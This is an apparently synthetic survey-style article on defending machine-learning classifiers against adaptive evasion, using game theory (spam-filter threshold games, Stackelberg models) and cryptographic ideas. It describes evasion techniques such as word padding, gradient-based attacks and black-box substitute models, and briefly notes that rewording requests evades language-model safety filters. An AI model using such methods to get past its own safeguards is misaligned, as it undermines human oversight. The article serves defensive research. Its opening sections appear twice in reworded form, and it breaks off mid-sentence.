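# Game-theoretic and cryptographic defences against adaptive evasion of machine-learning classifiers

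## What is evasion, and which ideas from game theory and cryptography apply to it?

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Spammers do it to mail filters, malware authors to virus scanners, fraudsters to the systems that screen payments, and some chatbot users to the filters that screen harmful requests. Evasion is difficult to stop because when an operator updates the classifier, the people trying to get past it change what they send. Some researchers model the operator and the evaders as players in a game. Others use secret keys and hard computational problems from cryptography, or design algorithms that keep learning for as long as the evasion continues.

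### Classifiers, errors and perturbation sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Its designers collect labelled examples and run a learning algorithm, which sets the function's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to fit the examples. The classifier's error is the share of new inputs that it labels wrongly. For a spam filter, this measure counts letting spam through and blocking legitimate mail equally, although the two mistakes have quite different consequences.

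Suppose a toy spam filter gives each word a weight: +2 for "winner", +2 for "guaranteed", +1 for "prize", −1.5 for "meeting", −1 for "regards" and 0 for everything else. It adds up the weights of the words in a message, counting each word once, and blocks the message if the total exceeds 1. A message with "winner" and "prize" scores 3, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "regards", the score drops to 0.5 and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes real spammers padding their emails with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation.

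Evasion differs from poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the examples a classifier learns from. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) places poisoning in the training stage. Evasion happens after training, when the classifier is already in use. An input that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong label is called an adversarial example.

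To say how well a classifier resists evasion, one has to say which alterations count. The perturbation set of an input $x$ is the collection of altered versions $x'$ that the model of the attacker allows. Suppose the spammer may add at most two words. The message that scored 3 then gets through. A message that also contains "guaranteed" scores 5, and the best two words only bring it down to 2.5, so the filter still blocks it. On these two messages the ordinary error is zero and the worst-case error is one half. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the general form of this quantity. With $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for a loss that is large when the label is wrong, it is

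$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker picks the most damaging allowed version of each input, and the formula averages the damage over inputs. (In spam filtering, only the spam gets altered, since senders of legitimate mail don't want to be blocked.) The maximum in the formula makes this damage hard to measure, because random trials can miss rare failures that an attacker deliberately looks for. A few thousand random trials give a decent estimate of average error, but Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion trials has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million of them.

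For images, the usual perturbation set contains every picture within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original, for example every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$. This set is mathematically convenient but describes attackers' actual constraints fairly poorly. A malware author, for instance, cares only whether the program still works, not whether the changes are small. Vorobeychik suggests in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the distance measures used in security and computer-vision papers come from each field's habits rather than from an analysis of threats. Carlini and colleagues accept that the distance-based model is highly limited, but argue that a classifier which fails even there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a classifier that resists small changes may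 still fail against those attackers.

The toy filter also shows why a defender can't just be stricter. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.4 would stop the padded message, but the filter would also block every legitimate email that scores between 0.4 and 1.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, he can only submit inputs and see the outputs, but this limits him less than it might seem. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model and find inputs that fool it, which often fool the real target too. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns* that a black-box attacker always knows something about the target. Anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and must have some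 idea of which changes to a program could affect how it classifies the program.

Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data. The relevant case for cryptographic defences is much narrower, with an attacker who knows everything except one short secret. Papers use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to check exactly what the attacker lacks than to rely on the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) notes that the same word is used for different assumptions, and Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret even in what they call a white-box evaluation.

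### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In most papers on adversarial examples, an adaptive attack is one "specifically designed to target a given defense", as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts it. The defence can stay fixed while the attacker studies it, or learns about it from its outputs, and then builds an attack against it. Testing a new defence only with attacks that predate it shows little about its strength, because their designers tuned them to other targets.

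In its other meaning, "adaptive" describes players who keep changing in response to each other. Dalvi and colleagues write of a "never-ending game" between spammers and filter designers, and Biggio and Roli describe part of it. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted-letter puzzles websites use to block spam bots, and designers responded with classifiers that work on visual features. The defender is adaptive here too, because it changes the classifier after seeing the attacks.

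Dalvi and colleagues distinguish evasion from "concept drift", in which the statistics of data change over time. Learning algorithms for concept drift already exist, but they do not let the change depend on the classifier itself, whereas the way spam changes depends on what the current filter blocks.

A defence can work under one meaning and fail under the other. For example, it can withstand an attacker who studies it once but fail against one who returns every week. A filter that its operator retrains every night may still be easy to evade between updates.

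### The vocabulary of games

In mathematics, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Suppose a mail operator has computing time for only one check per message, either a spelling check, which catches disguised words, or a padding check, which catches added words. The spammer has time for only one trick, either disguising words or adding them. If the check matches the trick, the operator gets 1 and the spammer gets −1. Otherwise, the operator gets −1 and the spammer gets 1.

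This game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. A best response is the move that gains a player the most against a given move of the opponent, so padding is the spammer's best response to the spelling check. A pure strategy is a single fixed move. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the operator answers padding with the padding check, the spammer answers that with disguise, and the cycle continues. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. If both players choose their move for each message by tossing a fair coin, half of the spam gets through and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

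Most real cases are general-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the operator loses when the filter blocks a legitimate email, but the spammer gains nothing from it, and each alteration the spammer makes lowers his payoff without raising the operator's. A college applicant who pays for test preparation to pass an admissions algorithm is even further from pure conflict, since she wants a place and has no interest in making the algorithm err. Economists and computer scientists study such cases as strategic classification. Vorobeychik thinks people make too much of the difference between these cases and pure conflict. He argues that maximising the classifier's error was only ever a stand-in for what attackers want, and that it has been a productive one.

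In a Stackelberg game, the leader moves first and the follower sees that move before replying. If the operator announces "spelling check" and sticks to it, the spammer pads every message and always wins. If she announces that she will toss a fair coin for each message, he gets only half of them through, because he knows the odds but not how the coin will land.

Biggio and Roli object that defending a classifier, unlike playing a board game, has no agreed rules, and that real attackers may not pursue the payoffs a game-theoretic model assigns them. An equilibrium computed from the wrong payoffs solves a different problem from the one the defender faces. The objection is fair, and no theorem about equilibria can settle it, because what real spammers want is an empirical question.

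### How cryptographers think about attackers

Cryptographers also define security through games, but they largely avoid assumptions about the adversary's motives. In a standard game for encryption, an adversary chooses two messages of equal length. A referee picks one at random, encrypts it under a secret key, and returns the result. The adversary then has to say which message was encrypted. Its advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds the 50% expected from guessing. The scheme counts as secure if every computationally bounded adversary (one limited to a stated amount of computation) has an advantage too small to matter. Because the definition doesn't assume a particular strategy, it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, unlike a list of known evasion tricks.

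The bound on computation matters because an adversary with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key requires up to $2^{128}$ attempts, and each further bit doubles that number. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* warns against capping the attacker's computation artificially. If an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, the difference is not evidence that the second defence is more robust. I think most cryptographers would say the two views are compatible, because an attacker can easily manage ten times the computation but cannot feasibly make $2^{128}$ attempts.

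## What is evasion, and which ideas from game theory and cryptography apply to it?

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Spammers use it against mail filters, malware authors against virus scanners, fraudsters against payment-screening systems, and some chatbot users against filters for harmful requests. It is difficult to prevent because evaders change what they send when the operator updates the classifier. Some researchers treat the two sides as players in a game. Others borrow secret keys and hard computational problems from cryptography, or design algorithms that keep learning for as long as the evasion continues.

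### Classifiers, errors and perturbation sets

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate". Its designers usually collect labelled examples and run a learning algorithm, which sets the numbers in the function (its parameters) to fit the examples. The classifier's error is the share of new inputs that it labels wrongly. For a spam filter, this measure counts letting spam through and blocking legitimate mail equally, though the two mistakes have quite different consequences.

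A toy spam filter gives each word a weight: +2 for "winner", +2 for "guaranteed", +1 for "prize", −1.5 for "meeting", −1 for "regards" and 0 for everything else. It counts each word in a message once and blocks the message if the weights add up to more than 1. A message with "winner" and "prize" scores 3 and is blocked. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "regards", the score drops to 0.5 and the message gets through with its sales pitch intact. Real spammers were doing this by 2004, when *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues) described them padding their emails with innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation.

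Tampering with the examples the filter learns from is a different attack, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls poisoning. Its catalogue of attacks on machine learning places poisoning in the training stage, whereas evasion happens after training, when the classifier is already in use. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to cause a wrong label.

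To say how well a classifier resists evasion, one has to say which alterations count. The perturbation set of an input $x$ is the collection of altered versions $x'$ that the model of the attacker allows. Suppose the spammer may add at most two words. The message that scored 3 then gets through. A message that also contains "guaranteed" scores 5, and the best two words only bring it down to 2.5, so the filter still blocks it. On these two messages the ordinary error is zero and the worst-case error is one half. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the general form of this quantity. With $S(x)$ for the perturbation set, $f$ for the classifier, $y$ for the true label and $L$ for a loss that is large when the label is wrong, it is

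$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker picks the worst allowed version of each input, and the formula averages the damage over inputs. In spam filtering, only spammers alter their messages, so for legitimate mail $S(x)$ contains just the original message. The maximum makes the damage hard to measure, because an attacker searches for failures instead of sampling at random. A few thousand random trials give a decent estimate of average error, but if a system fails once in a billion trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

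For images, the usual perturbation set contains every picture within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original, for example every picture in which no pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$. This set is mathematically convenient but describes attackers' actual constraints fairly poorly. A malware author needs the program to keep working, but doesn't need the changes to be small. Vorobeychik suggests in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that security papers and computer-vision papers settled on different distances largely out of habit, not from any analysis of threats. Carlini and colleagues accept that the distance-based model is highly limited, but defend it on the ground that a classifier that fails even there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This argument doesn't cover classifiers that pass the test, so passing shows much less than failing.

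The toy filter also shows why a defender can't just be stricter. Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.4 would stop the padded message, but it would also block every legitimate email that scores between 0.4 and 1.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Even so, according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and try the results on the real target. Biggio and Roli (2017) add in *Wild Patterns* that a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. For example, anyone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware and must have some idea of which changes to a program could affect its output.

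Grey-box covers the cases between white-box and black-box. NIST's examples are an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, and one who knows the parameters but not the training data. The interesting case for cryptographic defences is much narrower, with an attacker who knows everything except one short secret. Papers use these labels inconsistently, so it is safer to check exactly what the attacker lacks than to rely on the label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports that researchers use the same word for different assumptions, and Carlini and colleagues allow a small secret even in what they call a white-box evaluation.

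### Two meanings of "adaptive"

In most papers on adversarial examples, an adaptive attack is one "specifically designed to target a given defense", as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) puts it. The defence can stay fixed while the attacker studies it, or learns about it from its outputs, and then builds an attack to suit it. We learn little from testing a new defence only with attacks that predate it, because their designers tuned them to something else.

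In the other sense of "adaptive", the attacker keeps changing and the defender changes the classifier in response. Dalvi and colleagues write of a "never-ending game" between spammers and filter designers, and Biggio and Roli describe part of it. In 2005 spammers began to put their text inside images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with fingerprints of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep spam bots out, and designers responded with classifiers that use visual features.

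Dalvi and colleagues distinguish evasion from "concept drift", in which the statistics of the data change over time. Learning algorithms for concept drift already exist, but they do not account for changes that depend on the classifier itself. Spam, for example, changes in a particular direction because of what the current filter blocks.

A defence might withstand an attacker who studies it once but fail against one who returns every week. Conversely, a filter that its operator retrains every night may be easy to evade between updates.

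### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of moves. Suppose a mail operator has computing time for one check per message, either a spelling check, which catches disguised words, or a padding check, which catches added words. The spammer has time for one trick, either disguising words or padding the message. If the check matches the trick, the operator gets 1 and the spammer gets −1; otherwise, the operator gets −1 and the spammer gets 1.

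This game is zero-sum, because whatever one player gains the other loses. A best response is the move that does best against a given move by the opponent, so padding is the spammer's best response to the spelling check. A pure strategy is a single fixed move. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because the operator answers padding with the padding check, the spammer switches to disguise, the operator returns to the spelling check, and the cycle repeats. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves. If both players choose their move for each message by tossing a fair coin, half of the spam gets through and neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

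Many real cases are general-sum, meaning that one side's loss need not equal the other's gain. In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, the operator loses when the filter blocks a legitimate email, but the spammer gains nothing from it. Each alteration the spammer makes also lowers his own payoff without raising the operator's. A college applicant who pays for test preparation to pass an admissions algorithm is even further from pure conflict, since she wants a place and has no interest in making the algorithm err. Such cases are called strategic classification. Vorobeychik thinks the difference matters less than it seems. He argues that maximising the classifier's error was only ever a stand-in for what attackers want, and that it has been a productive one.

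In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, moves first, and the follower sees that move before replying. If the operator announces that she will always use the spelling check, the spammer pads every message and gets them all through. If she announces that she will toss a fair coin to choose the check for each message, he gets only half of them through, because he knows the odds but not the result of each toss.

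Biggio and Roli object to game-theoretic models in general because defending a classifier, unlike playing a board game, has no well-defined rules, and real attackers may not pursue the payoffs the theorist assigns them. The objection is fair, and no theorem about equilibria can settle it, since what real spammers want is an empirical question.

### How cryptographers think about attackers

Cryptographers also define security through games, but they largely avoid guessing at the adversary's motives. In a standard game for encryption, an adversary chooses two messages of equal length. A referee picks one at random, encrypts it under a secret key and returns the result, and the adversary has to say which message it was. The adversary's advantage is the amount by which its success rate exceeds the 50% it would get by guessing. The scheme counts as secure if every computationally bounded adversary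 (one limited to a stated amount of computation) has an advantage too small to matter. Because the definition assumes no particular strategy, it, unlike a list of known evasion tricks, covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Cryptography bounds the adversary's computation because an adversary with unlimited time could try every key. A 128-bit key can take up to $2^{128}$ attempts, and each further bit doubles that number. This bound is compatible with the warning in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* against artificially capping the attacker's computation. The paper argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. An attacker can overcome a factor of ten by waiting, but not a factor of $2^{128}$. It is much harder to determine whether a classifier can ever impose a computational gap of that kind on its attackers.

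Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no test with bounded computing power can distinguish a sample of one from a sample of the other noticeably better than guessing. The textbook example is a generator that stretches a short random key into a long string of bits. The strings can't be truly random, since there are far fewer keys than possible strings of that length, but if the generator is good, no feasible test can distinguish them from coin tosses. A defender against evasion may want to flag suspicious inputs instead of labelling them correctly. If an attacker can produce inputs that are computationally indistinguishable from ordinary ones, no flagging rule the defender can feasibly compute will work.

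In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design. In its modern wording, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A key is short and easy to replace, but a design that thousands of people use is hard to change, and somebody will eventually leak, steal or reverse-engineer it.

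Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. They say a defender may keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Classifiers that depend on a secret key must meet the same two conditions. A defender may also use fresh randomness for every input, provided the attacker is assumed to know the distribution. Adding the same secret random vector to every output doesn't work, because an attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the output he expected from the one he got.

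Of cryptography's practices, proving security carries over least well to machine learning. NIST notes that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs (proofs that hold against unlimited computation), so most defences are trusted because they seem to work in practice. Everyday encryption mostly lacks such proofs too, but it has security proofs that assume certain problems are hard to solve. Some defences for classifiers come with certificates, but Carlini and colleagues observe that these generally guarantee only that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of specific inputs, and give no assurance about the next input to arrive.

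In both game theory and cryptography, a commitment binds the person who makes it, but the two fields differ in what the opponent gets to see. In game theory, commitment means fixing one's strategy where the opponent can see it and cannot expect it to change, as the operator did when she announced her check. In cryptography, a commitment scheme fixes a value now while hiding it, like a sealed envelope, so that one can reveal it later but not alter it. An operator who publishes her filter has committed in the game theorist's sense. If she publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of the filter, mixed with a random value so that nobody can test guesses against it, spammers learn nothing about the rule, but an auditor can later check that she didn't swap it for another.

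### From spam filters to language models

At an MIT spam conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that a spammer could use one learning filter to find which words to add to a message to get it past another. That August, Dalvi and colleagues published their game between spammer and filter, in which they assumed that the spammer knows the filter perfectly. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it.

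These filters were linear, meaning that they added up weights as the toy filter does. For some years researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive strategy they could conceive worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files. According to Biggio and Roli, Biggio and several colleagues then computed the gradient of such classifiers, the direction in which a small change to the input changes the output fastest. They used it to alter malicious inputs, within a fixed limit on the total change, so that the classifier would be as confident as possible that the inputs were legitimate. Šrndić and Laskov then used that attack and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, and that their first attack had succeeded so rarely because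 it suited its target badly.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues made much the same discovery at about the same time, while trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected to see visible changes to the object or the background, but found changes that people could barely notice. Researchers soon proposed many defences, and many attacks on those defences. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported attacks on seven of them. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some test against an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017, but Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen that they chose from leading conferences.

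Evasion outside the laboratory has often been cruder. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients. In the second half of 2020, a US identity-verification service counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some by people wearing masks.

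The same problem has since arisen with language models. Their developers add safeguards against harmful use, and attackers look for wordings that get past them. NIST lists such attacks under "direct prompting" and keeps "evasion" for older kinds of classifier, but where the safeguard is itself a classifier that screens requests, rewording a request to get past it is evasion in the same sense as for spam. The perturbation set is much harder to define than for images, because nearly every word of a request can change without changing what the user is asking for.

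## How are attacker and defender modelled as players in a game?

A game model of evasion must specify who moves first, what each player gains or loses, and what each knows about the other. These decisions matter a lot, even when the defender chooses only a single number.

### A filter with one threshold

Suppose a filter gives every email a score and flags those that score $t$ or more. Legitimate emails make up 40% of the mail, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6. The other 60% is spam, with scores spread evenly between 0.4 and 1. The operator wants the fewest mistakes, counting missed spam and flagged legitimate mail equally.

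If nobody evades, her best threshold is 0.4. The filter then catches all the spam and wrongly flags the third of legitimate mail that scores above 0.4, so the error is 0.4 × 1/3 = 0.133. Raising the threshold slightly would let through more additional spam than additional legitimate mail.

Now suppose a spammer can lower a score by up to 0.2, and does so only if the mail then passes. With the threshold at 0.4, the spam that started between 0.4 and 0.6 now passes. That is a third of the spam, or 0.2 of all mail, so the error rises to 0.333.

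An operator who expects this can do better. For any threshold between 0.2 and 0.6, the filter misses the spam that started below $t+0.2$, so the error is

$$\underbrace{\tfrac{2}{3}(0.6-t)}_{\text{legitimate mail flagged}}+\underbrace{(t-0.2)}_{\text{spam missed}}=0.2+\tfrac{t}{3}.$$

This is smallest at $t=0.2$, where it equals 0.267. No spam can get under that threshold, because the lowest-scoring spam starts at 0.4. Going below 0.2 only blocks more legitimate mail. Even at 0.2, the filter flags two thirds of legitimate mail, which a real mail service would not accept.

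The threshold of 0.2 is also unstable. No disguise can succeed against it, so spammers send their mail unchanged. But against unchanged mail the operator would rather have a threshold of 0.4, which reduces the error to 0.133. If she is free to change the threshold, she goes back to 0.4, and the spammers start disguising their mail again. Suppose they take the spam that scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and lower its scores by the full 0.2. No spam now scores between 0.4 and 0.6, so she raises the threshold to 0.6, which lets through all the legitimate mail and no additional spam. The spammers respond by disguising the mail that scores between 0.6 and 0.8, and she returns to 0.4.

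| Threshold | Error before spammers respond | Error after they respond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

No other threshold is stable either. At 0.2 or below, spammers leave their mail alone and the defender prefers 0.4. Between 0.2 and 0.6, spammers have moved all the spam that scored just above the threshold to below it, leaving only legitimate mail just above, so she gains by raising the threshold. At 0.6 or above, all spam still scores at least 0.4, disguised or not, so she does better at 0.4. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

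This conclusion depends on the rule that spammers don't disguise mail in vain. If spammers lost nothing by disguising mail and lowered every score by 0.2 out of habit, 0.2 would be the operator's best reply and no spammer would gain by changing, so the game would have a pure equilibrium.

Committing to a threshold of 0.2 lowers the error to 0.267, from 0.333 for a filter that ignores evasion. Whether commitment also beats readjusting the threshold each time the spammers adapt depends on who responds faster. If the spammers respond at once, the error under readjustment alternates between 0.333 and 0.4, so commitment is better. If both sides take equally long, the error under readjustment averages 0.267 over the cycle, the same as under commitment. If the spammers are slower, readjusting is better. Moving first can also be a disadvantage, as it was for the operator who announced that she would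 always use the spelling check. The threshold game differs in that it contains a move that no disguise can beat.

### The cheapest disguise and the best reply to it

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004, a spammer changes the words in his emails, and each change reduces his payoff. In their experiments, he gains 20 for every spam that gets through and, in the simplest version, loses 1 for each word he adds. The filter's operator gains 1 for each correct label and loses 1 for each missed spam. She loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email she blocks, depending on the experiment. Each player knows all of the other's payoffs, and the spammer also knows the filter's parameters.

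The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It works like the toy filter with "winner" and "prize", but sets each word's weight according to how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. Call the amount by which a message $x$ exceeds the threshold its gap. If change $i$ costs $W_i$ and lowers the score by $\Delta_i$, the spammer looks for the set of changes $C$ that solves

$$\min_{C}\ \sum_{i\in C}W_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in C}\Delta_i\ \ge\ \text{gap}(x).$$

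The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than he gains by getting through. Adding "meeting" and "regards" to the toy message that scored 3 lowered its score by 2.5, enough to close the gap of 2. The changes cost 2, and the spammer stood to earn 20, so they were worth making. Finding the lowest-cost set of changes is in general a version of the knapsack problem (choosing items by weight and value), which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Dalvi and colleagues get round this by rounding the weights and then building up the answer word by word. In the version where the spammer adds words, this took less than 5 milliseconds per email.

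The operator then works out what spam will look like after the spammer has done this. Write $A(x)$ for what he sends in place of $x$. The probability that a spam email arrives in the form $x'$ is

$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}),$$

which adds up all the original messages that he would have turned into $x'$. She puts this in place of the old probability and otherwise classifies as before. An innocent-looking email becomes suspicious if it is the cheapest disguise for a lot of likely spam. More surprisingly, some spammy-looking emails become innocent, because a spammer could have disguised them cheaply and would not have sent them as they were. The same thing happened in the threshold game, where only legitimate mail remained between 0.4 and 0.6.

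Dalvi and colleagues tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before any evasion. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words, it missed all 481. The filter designed to anticipate this evasion missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, whereas the ordinary filter had blocked two messages. When the spammer had to replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new filter missed 164.

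These are very good results, but the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the new filter's designers assumed. The formula implies that a spammer who could have disguised his mail but didn't would get it past the filter. Dalvi and colleagues list adversaries who play badly among the problems left to solve.

They also didn't look for an equilibrium in general, partly because of the size of the game. With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages and $2^{2^n}$ possible classifiers, so ten features give $2^{1024}$ possible classifiers. Each side moves once, but when they let the game with added words continue for more rounds, the operator's payoff kept alternating between two values. Spammers dropped their favourite innocent words once the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent, then used them again one round later.

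### When both sides move at once

*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) studies a game in which neither player sees the other's move, and gives conditions under which it has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Christian Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof, an inference from properties of two matrices to a property of their sum that isn't valid in general. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives a corrected theorem.

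In their game the learner chooses a vector of weights $w$, and the sender changes each message in a training sample from $x_i$ to $\dot x_i$. (The sender stands for everybody who sends mail, honest or not.) With $y_i$ for the true label and the most common choice of penalties, the two players want to minimise

$$\theta_L(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{L,i}\,\ell_L(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

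$$\theta_S(w,\dot x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{S,i}\,\ell_S(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i)+\frac{\rho_S}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\dot x_i-x_i\rVert^2.$$

In this general-sum game, the losses $\ell_L$ and $\ell_S$ measure how much each player dislikes the score a message gets, and the factors $c$ weight each message by how much it matters to that player. The last term in each player's cost function penalises large weights for the learner and large changes to the mail for the sender.

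Both players know both cost functions. It matters that there is only one equilibrium, because if there were two, and the learner played her part of one while the sender played his part of the other, the result could be arbitrarily bad for both.

At least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex and smooth, the penalties are strongly convex (they curve upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere), and each player's set of moves is bounded, closed and convex. The threshold game fails this test, since an email either passes or doesn't and the spammer's payoff jumps at the threshold. For the equilibrium to be unique, Brückner and colleagues also require the two losses to have the same curvature and the penalties to be large enough. With the penalties above and equal weight on every message, the second requirement comes down to

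$$\rho_L\,\rho_S>\tau^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the largest possible value of half the sum of the two losses' slopes, ignoring its sign. For a pair of logistic losses that mirror each other, $\tau$ is at most 1/2, so a product above 1/4 is enough. The proof combines the directions in which each player would like to adjust his or her own move, and shows that under these conditions the adjustments can't come to rest at two different points.

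In practice, the condition requires the learner to keep her weights small ($\rho_L$ is large) if senders face little penalty for changing their mail ($\rho_S$ is small). Small weights are sensible anyway when old mail is a poor guide to new mail. Requiring equal curvature is harder to justify, because nothing about spammers suggests that it should hold. Convexity is also hard to justify for features that record whether a word is present. According to Brückner and colleagues, letting the model's sender use values between absent and present usually gives a filter that is more cautious than necessary, though less cautious than one built for the worst case.

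### When the spammer sees the filter first

A spammer who can send test messages to a filter learns something about it before he writes his campaign, so the moves aren't really simultaneous. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warn that a learner who plays her Nash strategy then has no guarantee at all. They make her the leader instead, so her problem becomes

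$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\dot x}\ \theta_L(w,\dot x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot x\in\arg\min_{x'}\ \theta_S(w,x').$$

This is a bilevel optimisation problem, because one of its constraints is itself an optimisation problem. The learner has to work out the sender's best reply to every $w$ she considers. If several replies are equally good for him, the maximum means that she plans for the one that is worst for her.

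Bilevel problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer find a manageable case, in which the sender's loss is smooth and convex, changes cost him the squared distance, and he can produce any point in the feature space. His best reply is then to push every message straight against the filter's weights:

$$\dot x_i=x_i-\delta_i\,w,\qquad \delta_i=\frac{n\,c_{S,i}}{\rho_S}\,\ell_S'(w\cdot\dot x_i,\,y_i).$$

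So the inner optimisation reduces to one equation per message, and standard software can search for a solution, though it may find only a local optimum. If the sender's loss is the score and all messages matter equally to him, $\delta_i$ is $1/\rho_S$ for every message and every score falls by $\lVert w\rVert^2/\rho_S$. This is the same uniform reduction as in the threshold example, except that the learner can limit it by choosing smaller weights. With a suitable loss for the learner, the best filter is an existing method, the support vector machine with uneven margins, which requires a wider margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

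Brückner and Scheffer compared the filters on four email collections. For each collection, they trained every filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest part and tested it on later mail in chronological order. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss did significantly better than an ordinary support vector machine in 69 comparisons and worse in 6. Against the filter from the simultaneous game, the count was 16 to 14, practically a draw. Against a version in which the sender wants only to maximise the learner's loss, the count was 48 to 9.

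So giving the sender interests of his own helped, while the order of moves made hardly any difference. But the emails were historical, and their writers had never seen these filters. The test shows how well each filter worked as spam changed, which isn't quite the same as how well it would work against spammers who were studying it. The game-theoretic filters gained little on a collection that covered only three months, and their advantage shrank as the training set grew.

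The 2011 and 2012 papers disagree about which order of moves is more realistic. Brückner and colleagues call the Stackelberg model pessimistic in most cases, because email providers and card companies don't publish full descriptions of their defences. Each paper is right about some attackers, and the choice of model depends on how much a spammer can find out by probing.

### People who want a better result

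Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Classification*, also let the classifier move first, but their follower may be a college applicant instead of a spammer. They call the players Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$ that outputs +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant starts with features $x$, can change them to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$, and receives

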